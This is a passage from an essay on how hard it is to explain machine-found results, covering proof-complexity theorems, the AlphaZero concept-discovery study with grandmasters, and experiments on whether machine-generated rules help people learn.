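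Newer theorems address an explainer that already has a proof. A formula may lack a short resolution refutation because it is satisfiable and so has no refutation, or because it is unsatisfiable but all its refutations are long, as with the pigeonhole clauses. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) poses the task of deciding which reason applies, given the formula and a correct proof that it has no short refutation. The answer is immediate when that proof is a short resolution proof of Atserias and Müller's version of the statement, since such proofs exist only if the formula is satisfiable. However, *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) shows that the task is NP-hard, under reductions that may take slightly more than polynomial time, for proofs in Frege systems whose lines nest "and" and "or" to a small fixed depth, and in all stronger systems.

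I read this theorem as a limit on mining proofs for further facts, and only a weak limit on explaining them. So I don't think it contradicts the reply that explaining is easier because the explainer starts from the answer. The construction joins an arbitrary formula to a pigeonhole formula with "or". The pigeonhole part cannot be satisfied, so the combination has a solution only if the original formula does. The pigeonhole part also ensures that the combination has no short resolution refutation, whether or not the original formula has a solution, and the proof relies only on this. An explainer that says "there is no short refutation, because the formula contains a pigeonhole problem" has given the proof's real reason. It cannot tell whether the original formula has a solution, but the proof contains no information about that.

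### The smallest reason for a decision

Explanations of a classifier's decisions raise a similar problem. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that rejects a paper submitted to a journal. One possible explanation is that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 point, and the program rejects every such paper. This is a *sufficient reason*, a set of the input's features that fixes the output however the other features vary. The full list of features is always a sufficient reason, but it is useless as an explanation, so people want the smallest one.

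They worked out how hard such questions are for three kinds of model: decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions; perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold; and simple neural networks with several layers.

| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features suffice? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
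| Do some k features, or fewer, suffice? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would changing at most k features flip the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. A coNP-complete problem is as hard as showing that a set of clauses has no solution. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP for a machine that could get the answer to any NP question in a single step, and its hardest problems are probably harder than anything in NP. Explaining the network's output is hard at two levels, because an explainer must search through sets of features and, for each set, check that no values of the remaining features would change the output.

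Running the network on one input is quick, so finding the smallest reason for a decision can take far more work than making the decision. To that extent, the explainer must be more capable than the parity argument implies. But the difficulty comes partly from requiring the smallest reason. With a decision diagram, an explainer can start with all the features and remove them one at a time until every remaining feature is needed. The result may not be the smallest reason, but finding it takes only polynomial time. For a neural network, even checking whether a set of features is sufficient is hard in the worst case. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right notion of interpretability. Also, a sufficient reason accounts for a wrong decision as well as for a right one.

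### Conviction without understanding

A weak checker can verify the claims of a far stronger prover. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which a checker with limited time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true statement, and no prover may convince it of a false one except with small probability. Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include deciding who wins from a given position in many board games, if the number of moves is reasonably bounded.

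The pigeonhole clauses show how this works. The prover claims that none of the 2¹¹⁰ ways of setting the 110 variables satisfies all 561 clauses. The checker turns the clauses into a polynomial that equals 1 for a setting that satisfies them all and 0 for any other, so the claim becomes that the polynomial's values add up to zero. All arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than 2¹¹⁰. The exchange then takes one round for each variable:

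1. The prover sends the sum over all the later variables, as a polynomial in the current variable alone. Its degree is at most 11, because each variable occurs in eleven clauses.
2. The checker confirms that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the total that the prover last claimed.
3. The checker picks a random number for the variable, and the polynomial's value there becomes the next total that the prover has to justify.

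After 110 rounds, every variable has a number, and the checker evaluates the original polynomial once itself. A prover that starts with a false total has to send a false polynomial to support it. Two different polynomials of degree 11 agree at no more than 11 points, so a random number almost always leaves the prover with another false total to support, which the checker detects in the final evaluation.

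At the end, the checker is almost certain that eleven pigeons do not fit into ten holes, but it has learned nothing about why. If one pigeon is removed, it has to start again. A prover can therefore convince a checker that is far less capable than itself, but asking the checker's questions does not help an audience understand why the claim is true.

### A theorem that may have no short explanation

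The pigeonhole refutations are long because resolution cannot express the idea that would shorten them, but other proofs may be long because no such idea exists. Suppose somebody colours each of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on red or blue, and tries to avoid any a + b = c in which all three numbers have the same colour. This becomes impossible at 5. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

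The same question for a² + b² = c² instead of a + b = c stayed open for decades, and Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that a suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. They split the problem into a million cases and ran SAT solvers on 800 processor cores for about two days. The proof is almost 200 terabytes long. They also published a 68-gigabyte certificate that anyone can use to rebuild it, and described proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

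Part of the result still has a short explanation. In every successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², neither colour is possible for 7,825. This restructures the argument around the lemma that those four numbers must have those colours, which only the enormous computation supports.

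No one knows whether better proofs exist. In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Heule suggests that there may be no proof shorter than a terabyte, and that the many people who expect compact proofs to be found are probably wrong for many problems. *The Science of Brute Force* calls a short, provable statement *alien* if all its proofs are very long. Logicians can construct artificial examples with Gödel's methods, so such statements certainly exist, but it is not known whether any natural ones do.

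The Erdős discrepancy problem, about imbalances that every sequence of +1s and −1s must contain, is a reason for caution. SAT solvers settled its first open case with a proof of about a gigabyte, and a general mathematical proof followed. The general proof explains why the imbalance must eventually appear, but we still rely on computation for the exact length at which it does, 1,161. Similarly, the triples theorem could have a readable proof that every colouring eventually fails, but no readable explanation of why this happens at 7,825. The size of the existing proof is little evidence of whether a readable one exists, since a solver restricted to resolution would also have produced a giant proof of the pigeonhole principle.

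If a theorem has no short explanation, a more capable explainer does not help. Heule is content with that. In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), he recalls that the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the triples proof "the most disgusting proof ever", and replies that mathematicians overvalue understanding and undervalue trust. Trust is a reasonable goal for a railway safety check, but trusting a proof leaves the why-correct question unanswered.

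### Worst cases and ordinary proofs

Nearly all of these hardness results concern worst cases. They rule out a method that is fast on every input, and their proofs rely on formulas constructed to be hard. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet modern SAT solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of clauses. Atserias and Müller point out that an algorithm can find *treelike* resolution refutations, which derive a clause afresh each time they use it, in only slightly more than polynomial time.

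Even the pigeonhole principle is easier to prove than Haken's theorem suggests if a program can use a stronger proof system. Grosof and colleagues describe specialised programs that find short proofs of the principle, including some in a system that needs no new variables. A reader also rarely needs the shortest proof or the smallest reason. One good lemma may be enough, and none of the theorems above shows that such a lemma is hard to find in a typical case. Practical attempts to shorten formal proofs are better evidence about ordinary mathematics than these theorems are.

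Some subjects are probably closer to the worst case than others. A program that checks a SAT solver's proof can also list which of the original clauses the proof used. According to *The Science of Brute Force*, this list is often short in hardware verification, and it shows an engineer that large parts of a design don't affect its safety. In problems like the Pythagorean triples, the list usually includes a large share of the clauses, so an explainer can discard little.

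## Teaching grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero

Chess offers a more direct test than complexity theory of how capable an explainer must be. AlphaZero plays better than any person, learned without human games, and cannot describe what it does. DeepMind researchers built a method that could not play chess itself but could search AlphaZero for chess ideas people might not have. They then used the results to teach four of the world's best players.

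### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an expected result. The search uses the network to examine continuations, and training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search selected.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used *linear probes* to check whether the network contained familiar concepts, a sensible step before looking for new ones. Each of the network's twenty main layers turns a position into 16,384 numbers, its activations. A probe takes a weighted sum of these and tries to predict a concept that people have already defined, such as whether the side to move still has both bishops. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games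 and scored it on 30,000 others. Some concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and they programmed another 116 themselves.

Many of the probes worked. In a longer first version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that a probe halfway through the trained network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes on an untrained network did far worse. After 128,000 training steps, the piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation were close to the ones beginners learn. So a solver trained without human games can still end up with some human concepts, presumably because those concepts reflect the game. This overlap makes an explainer's job easier.

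A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have detected something else that tends to occur with the concept. For example, a queen that shields its king from attack also cannot move out of danger without exposing the king to check, so it is hard to tell which of these two facts the network represents.

Probes also cannot reveal a new concept. Training one requires the concept's value in every training position, so somebody must have defined the concept first. McGrath and colleagues tried splitting the network's activity into components without labels, but they could not explain most of the components in the later layers. The accuracy of many probes levelled off about halfway through the network, so the later layers were either choosing the move or computing something the probes didn't cover. McGrath and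 colleagues end by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

### A direction that separates chosen plans from rejected ones

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues addressed that question in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and the final version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the method in detail. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, called a *concept vector*.

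The researchers began with two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on Elo, the chess rating scale. With that gap, the stronger side can expect to score about 61%. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves. The differences between the versions must have emerged late in training, so they are unlikely to be something simple like the value of a rook.

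For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies the line of play it prefers and others that it examined and rejected. If there is a reason for the preferred plan, something should be more present along that line than along the others. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activations of one layer after *t* steps along the preferred line, and *z*ₜ,ⱼ⁻ the activations after *t* steps along a rejected line that branches off at step *j*. The method finds the vector *v* that solves

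minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ,ⱼ⁻ for all *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *T̃*.

Here *v* · *z* is the sum of the products of matching entries, *T* is the length of the preferred line, and *T̃* is the latest branching point considered, usually five steps before the end. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and keeping it small forces most of them to zero. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. The method leaves out pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. The problem is convex, so standard software can reliably find the best solution.

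A vector of zeros satisfies every condition as written, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin, say 1. Suppose a layer had only three units, and activity on the preferred line minus activity on the rejected line was (2, −1, −2) after one step and (2, 3, 1) after two. The smallest vector that meets both conditions is (0.5, 0, 0). Its only nonzero entry is for the first unit, the only one that was more active on the preferred line after both steps.

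This procedure needs no human labels and doesn't refer to kings, pawns or plans. Its output is a vector, a list of numbers with no name or description. To interpret a vector, one has to look at its *prototypes*, which are other positions where the preferred and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether a vector's prototypes could teach anything. The student was the latest saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measured how often it chose the final version's move on the rest. They counted a concept as teachable if the student improved on prototypes it had not seen.

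The same student learned much less when it was trained, for comparison, on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level that ordinary self-play takes between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations to reach. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors, which the paper attributes to the requirement that the student start with so little agreement.

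The students trained on prototypes did better than those trained on random positions even when both were tested on random positions. So part of the gain was general improvement at chess, and the prototypes may have helped partly because they were good general lessons. The test also doesn't show how AlphaZero found its moves, since positions grouped by a vector can be instructive even if that vector had no influence on AlphaZero's choice of move.

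The student was also very different from a grandmaster, so a lesson that improved it might be useless to one. The published training curves are for a version of AlphaZero after 16,000 training iterations. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the probing study, had reviewed games by a network at about that stage and found that it valued the pieces only crudely. That network lost all 100 games against a version trained for twice as long.

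The second filter tested for novelty. To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues had run positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they counted the independent directions in the resulting activity, called the rank. In layer 19, the last layer they examined in the main body of the network, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In the layer that outputs the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions had nearly equal ranks (728 and 730), so more varied boards alone do not explain the extra directions.

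They then asked whether each concept vector was easier to build from AlphaZero's directions or from the human ones. If *u*ᵢ are the first *k* directions from each source, the novelty score is

min over β of ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*u*ᵢ(human)‖² − min over γ of ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*u*ᵢ(AlphaZero)‖².

Each term is the error in the best possible reconstruction of *v*. A positive score means AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector better. Both sources contribute the same number of directions, because otherwise the source with the higher rank would have an advantage. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Together the two filters left fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

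This is a fairly weak notion of novelty. The calculation uses the human games only as AlphaZero's network represents them, and an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play would still look new. Schut and colleagues accept that the novelty of a chess idea is partly subjective, since a complicated idea usually has some connection to older ones such as sacrifice or long-term weakness. They chose the measure partly because their method gives no written description that an expert could judge.

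### Four players and thirteen concepts

The players were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on a chess site. All four have won world titles, though not all in the same form of chess. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, and the study had three phases:

1. The player chose a move in four puzzles for each concept and wrote down their thinking.
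2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. The player chose a move in new puzzles for the same concepts, again about four for each.

The puzzles were split between the first and third phases at random. The players never saw a name for a concept, and nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues published the scores without names:

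| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one prototype given to the players, White's queen and rooks are on the kingside, the right half of the board from White's point of view, and Black's king on f8 is poorly protected. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1, on White's back row, and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to reorganise, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that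 span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. Players can see from AlphaZero's continuation that the plan works, but they have to work out why for themselves.

In a second example, one of the grandmasters developed a bishop to e3, a sensible textbook move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White is better, but if the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. The reason can be stated in a sentence here, but a person has to notice it in AlphaZero's lines and write that sentence.

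In another prototype of the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, but that description would fit much of strong chess. They also computed how the vector relates to known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links roughly place the concept but don't define it. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before the training and two of four afterward.

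The players liked the ideas. Their comments included "clever", "something new" and "not natural", and one said of a position that it was "not easy to understand what to do". These comments show that the moves surprised the players, as expected given how the positions had been selected, but they are poor evidence that the players had understood a concept.

### What the players may have learned

The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. This does not fit the published counts. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of eleven correct answers. Those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors. As a cruder check, scores rose on eight of the ten concepts where they changed, and ten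 coin tosses produce eight or more heads about 5% of the time. Some improvement probably occurred, but its size is very uncertain. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that a larger one would be needed to draw statistical conclusions.

A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of players. The first puzzles showed everyone that the natural move was often not the answer, whatever the concept. A player who had just seen AlphaZero choose a queen retreat to c1 over an obvious attack might well look harder at strange retreats in the next set. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway, so they should be harder to influence in this way. That is reasonable, but the player who began with no correct answers out of twelve had plenty of room to adjust. For the machine students, the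 control was training on random positions. An equivalent for people would be to have some grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions for one concept and then test them on another.

Lichess raises a different doubt. A grandmaster often knows an idea and sees it in the position but rejects it after missing a move in the variations. On this view, using the bishop to provoke a weak pawn is an old idea, and AlphaZero calculated far enough to see that the queen sacrifice works only when the pawn is on h6. If so, the players lacked calculating power, which examples can't give them.

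This plausibly explains why the players missed the moves at first. It explains their improvement less convincingly, because nobody becomes much better at calculating by studying a dozen solved puzzles. But examples can teach a player which odd-looking moves are worth calculating, and much of what people call understanding in practical chess is knowledge of that kind. It is still unclear whether the players learned thirteen separate concepts or a single habit.

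Concepts are also hard to separate from calculation inside the networks. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off, and found twelve in which it predicted too high a score for White. In all twelve, Black's queen could be captured as part of an exchange, which suggests that the network had already taken the next move into account. Another probe could detect a threat of checkmate one move ahead. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of learned look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. If a network's activity in the current position reflects future moves, a concept vector may partly encode the result of a calculation. A person applying the concept would have to do that calculation some other way.

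### How much chess the method needed

The extraction procedure contained almost no chess knowledge of its own. It consisted of an optimiser, some linear algebra and a database of human games. AlphaZero provided the rest: its search produced the good and bad plans, its network produced the activations, its earlier versions served as students, and its preferred moves were used as the correct answers. In terms of the parity argument, an explainer with access to the solver needed almost none of the solver's ability.

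It could do so because it left the hardest part to the audience. The players, who were ranked in the top 0.004% worldwide, had to find what several positions had in common and decide when the same idea applied elsewhere. Schut and colleagues chose them because they thought only people at the limits of human knowledge would be close enough to the new concepts to learn them. They suggest that other players might need something other than prototypes. A club player shown the same four positions would probably find each one surprising and not see what connected them. An explainer for that player would have to say what matters in each position, which would require either much more chess ability or help from someone who had it.

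The study also skipped some grades of explanation. It tested the highest, whether a reader can find good moves in new positions, but never gave the players a restructured argument or a reason. Together, the players still found fewer than half of AlphaZero's moves on that test. A player who learned one of the concepts may win more games with it and still be unable to explain to anyone else why the queen belongs on c1.

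The method also depends on chess providing thousands of comparable positions, a search that ranks the alternatives it rejected, and answers that can be marked in seconds. A single long proof offers none of these in the same form. Its steps come with failed near-misses only if somebody kept the prover's search, and there may be no other theorems that use the same idea. Outsiders also cannot repeat the extraction on the original system, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

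Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. This would have helped with the puzzle about the queen's retreat. A player who captures on h5 and watches AlphaZero defend as Black would learn why the natural attack fails, instead of having to infer it from the success of another plan.

### New words for machine concepts

The puzzles avoided the need to put AlphaZero's concepts into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that in the long run people will have to extend their language instead, by coining words for concepts that machines have and people lack. (Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study.) Chess players have words like "fork", for a move that attacks two pieces at once, and "pin", for a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. Grandmasters could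 hardly discuss a game if they had to spell these out each time.

A good new word is neither too specific nor too general. A word for one exact arrangement of pieces would almost never come up. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is true in many games but too vague to help in any of them, and the descriptions in the grandmaster study are also too general. A new word also makes readers less likely to assume they already know the concept. Researchers once labelled part of a language model a "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the model's concept its own name, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

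They demonstrate the idea on a language model by adding new words to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent those words. Two of the words convey human concepts to the model, namely the length of a response and the diversity among responses. A third stands for the model's own concept of a good response. People can put this word in a prompt and learn from the outputs what the model rates highly. This is closer to what an explainer needs, but, as with the chess prototypes, people must still work out the concept from examples.

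One objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can convey any concept. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may exist, but reply that it would be too cumbersome for regular use, as talking about property would be without the word "house". This reply supports new words as a convenient way to use a concept once somebody has explained it, but it does not show that people need new words to understand the concept in the first place. Hewitt and colleagues also say that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. If Schut and colleagues had named the concept behind the queen's retreat, the four players would have had a label for the puzzles but would have known nothing more about the position.

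Hewitt and colleagues expect machand human concepts to move further apart once machines outperform people, since people by definition do not yet know how to do what such a machine does. This counts against another objection, that the problem will solve itself because the concepts of larger models will move closer to those of people. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues provide some evidence in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied another chess network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without any search, and tested whether six textbook ideas, such as control of the centre, could be detected in its layers. Detection was best in the early layers, where their strongest method was right about 80–85% of the time, and typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

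They also built a set of 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, making memorised openings useless. Detectors trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions. For knights on secure advanced squares, for example, accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers process chess in an "alien" way. They describe the drop on Chess960 as 10–20%, but their results show falls of between 1 and 12 percentage points. A detector can also fail on unfamiliar positions even when the network still represents the idea there in a slightly different form.

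The decline in the deeper layers also has a simpler explanation. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar decline in AlphaZero for threats and the balance of pieces, and suggested that the network either discards this information after using it or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The last layers only have to output a move, so the network may not need to keep a separate record that a knight is well placed once it has used that fact.

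## Whether people get better after seeing machine play or machine explanations

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts solved more puzzles afterwards, but nobody tested similar players who had studied something else. In 1988 the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a definition of machine learning with three levels, the highest of which requires such a comparison. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes the levels. A *weak* learner predicts better as it receives more data. A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than somebody who has studied only the data.

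*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that testing whether people improve makes explanation an empirical question. A system passes if people's scores rise, regardless of how clear its explanation looks to an expert. Since people have to handle new cases, the test belongs near the top of the grades of explanation. But people can also improve by following a rule without knowing why it works.

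### A perfect table and the human window

Michie thought it dangerous to let computers handle air-traffic control or nuclear alarms using knowledge that people could not interpret. He tested his ideas on chess endgames, which are small enough for a computer to solve completely. The computer works backwards from the final positions and records the correct result for every position with a given set of pieces. The resulting table is always correct, but it contains no concepts that explain its results.

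The computer scientist Ken Thompson built several such tables and invited International Masters to play the queen's side of an ending against one of them. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) quotes Michie's account, in which the machine defended in ways the masters found "bizarre and counter-intuitive", such as separating its king from its rook, and they were "left grasping air".

Nobody can memorise millions of positions or search each one from scratch at the board. Michie called the range between too much memory and too much calculation the *human window*, where rules are few enough to remember and quick enough to apply. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985), he describes two similar conditions that experts set for machine-made rules. The rules must make sense to the experts, who must also be able to check them mentally.

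His best example is a program that researchers in Illinois used to derive rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases from 307 diagnosed cases. Its rules misdiagnosed only one of 376 new plants. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in these diseases, had worked with the researchers on his own set of rules, which were right 83% of the time. He worked hard to improve them and reached 93%, then adopted the program's rules as his reference material. So an expert can use rules that are better than any he managed to write. Nobody seems to have tested whether Jacobsen also became better at diagnosing the diseases without consulting the program's rules.

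Results were weaker in a chess endgame. Thompson gave Michie's group a complete table for king and two bishops against king and knight, an ending in which a win can take more than sixty moves. John Roycroft, whom Michie considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending and then took a test. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that he could not master all of it but achieved "at least partial mastery". The table held the right answer for every position but no explanation of what the winning positions had in common, so Roycroft had to work that out himself. Because there was only one student and no comparison, we can't tell how much a good explainer would have helped.

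Michie and Hayes-Michie then chose a harder ending, two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked for their comments to be kept private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the players, although the ten who didn't reply may have had other reasons. Still, the task was only to restructure a line already known to be perfect, and some of the best players in the world apparently found it difficult. This is a small piece of evidence that explaining can be hard even for people who start from the answer.

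Michie and Hayes-Michie called subjects like this *ultra-complex domains*, meaning people have no effective concepts for them and may be unable to form any. They hoped programs would find the missing concepts and teach them to experts. Stephen Muggleton wrote the project's algorithms for finding intermediate concepts in raw data. Thirty years later, he and his colleagues ran the first experiment designed to meet the ultra-strong criterion.

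### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues gave an invented chemistry problem to 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who knew some logic and programming. The students had to work out which pairs of substances react exothermically. The facts came from a family tree with all the names changed, and the hidden rule was the definition of a grandparent. A program called Metagol had learned this rule from a few positive and negative examples.

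One group of 22 students saw the same examples and tried to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was right. The group then answered seven questions about new pairs, read Metagol's rules, and answered seven more. Without the student who had found the rule, the group's average score rose from 1.76 to 5.24. The other 21 students did an unrelated task first, then read the rules and answered only the second set of questions. They averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24, so practice on the first set does not explain the improvement.

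The first score is surprisingly low, since five of the seven questions were yes-or-no and a student who guessed at those would get 2.5 right on average. Many students probably didn't answer when they had no rule, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it was, though it was still large.

The result supports the view that recognising an idea can be much easier than finding it. The explainer was a program that printed four rules, which took no special skill. But every student already knew the idea and failed to find it because of the disguise, so the experiment does not show that a short list of rules could teach people a new concept.

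An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether shortening a definition makes it easier to use. Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students definitions of four family relations, with or without an extra definition of "parent" under a meaningless name. With this extra definition, which works like a lemma, defining a great-grandparent takes three rules instead of eight. The students did not generally score higher with the shorter version. They did marginally better (p = 0.09) only on great-grandparents, and only when the other names were also meaningless and nobody had asked them to interpret the relation first.

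The students had most trouble with "ancestor", which takes only four rules to define. They averaged about 4.2 out of 7 on it, against 6.2 for great-grandparents. The definition refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), so a reader has to apply it repeatedly while keeping track of the people in between. Some of the gap may be due to fatigue, because "ancestor" always came last. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an explainer's work can be judged by length alone, as it is in some compression methods.

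Students who could name a relation correctly also scored higher on questions about it. For "ancestor", they scored 5.75, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. A familiar name may let people reason from what they already know instead of working through the rules. Muggleton and colleagues note that success on the questions could instead have helped students recognise the relation.

### When a correct explanation makes people worse

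Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested whether machine explanations harm learners as well as help them. They first taught noughts and crosses to London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and workers recruited online, and found no consistent effect. They suspected that the adults already knew the game too well and that the pupils had limited attention and too much to take in.

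The Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and each territory carries one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets match the lines of noughts and crosses exactly, but players cannot see them as lines.

A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. It used the idea of a *pair*, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. All participants learned what a pair was, answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions, and then answered rotated and reflected versions of the 15 questions. There were two groups. Both saw the right answers during training, and one also saw MIPlain's rules applied to the position in words and pictures, with an explanation of why the wrong move failed.

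Ai and colleagues analysed 58 online participants whose first scores were near the average, with 29 in each group:

| Position | The machine's rule, in words | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | No clear difference |
| Win in two | Leave yourself two pairs and your opponent none | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | Leave yourself exactly one pair, so that once your opponent blocks it you have none but can win in two | Worse (p = 0.005) |

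All three rules are correct. The first saves no work because the player still has to look for the winning move. The second saves work because a player who counts pairs doesn't have to imagine each of the opponent's replies. Ai and colleagues think the third did harm because people learned only part of it. For example, a player who remembers only "leave yourself one pair" will make pairs that don't help them win, and might have done better by trying out moves.

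The statistical evidence is stronger for the harm than for the benefit. A strict correction for testing three kinds of position multiplies each p-value by three. The harm would still be significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.015), but the benefit would not (p = 0.084). A second sample, of students at the University of Bamberg, was too small to support a conclusion, with seven people in one group and two in the other.

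Ai and colleagues also asked some participants to describe their strategy in writing. For wins in two, only 2 of 37 descriptions from online participants who had seen the explanations were good, compared with 1 of 33 from those who had not. The questions favoured moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over, so these figures probably understate what people understood. Still, the explanations seem to have improved people's play more than their ability to say why a move was good. For wins in three, nobody in any group wrote a good description.

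### How complex a useful explanation can be

From these results Ai and colleagues propose a *cognitive window* with two limits, one on learning a rule and one on using it.

The limit on learning treats the reader as somebody searching through possible rules for the one the explanation means. Suppose that rules consist of clauses, that each clause follows one of *m* templates with at most *j* conditions, and that there are *p* basic notions to fill the gaps. If everybody in a group can take in at most *n* clauses, the largest search they can manage is

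*B* = *m*ⁿ × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

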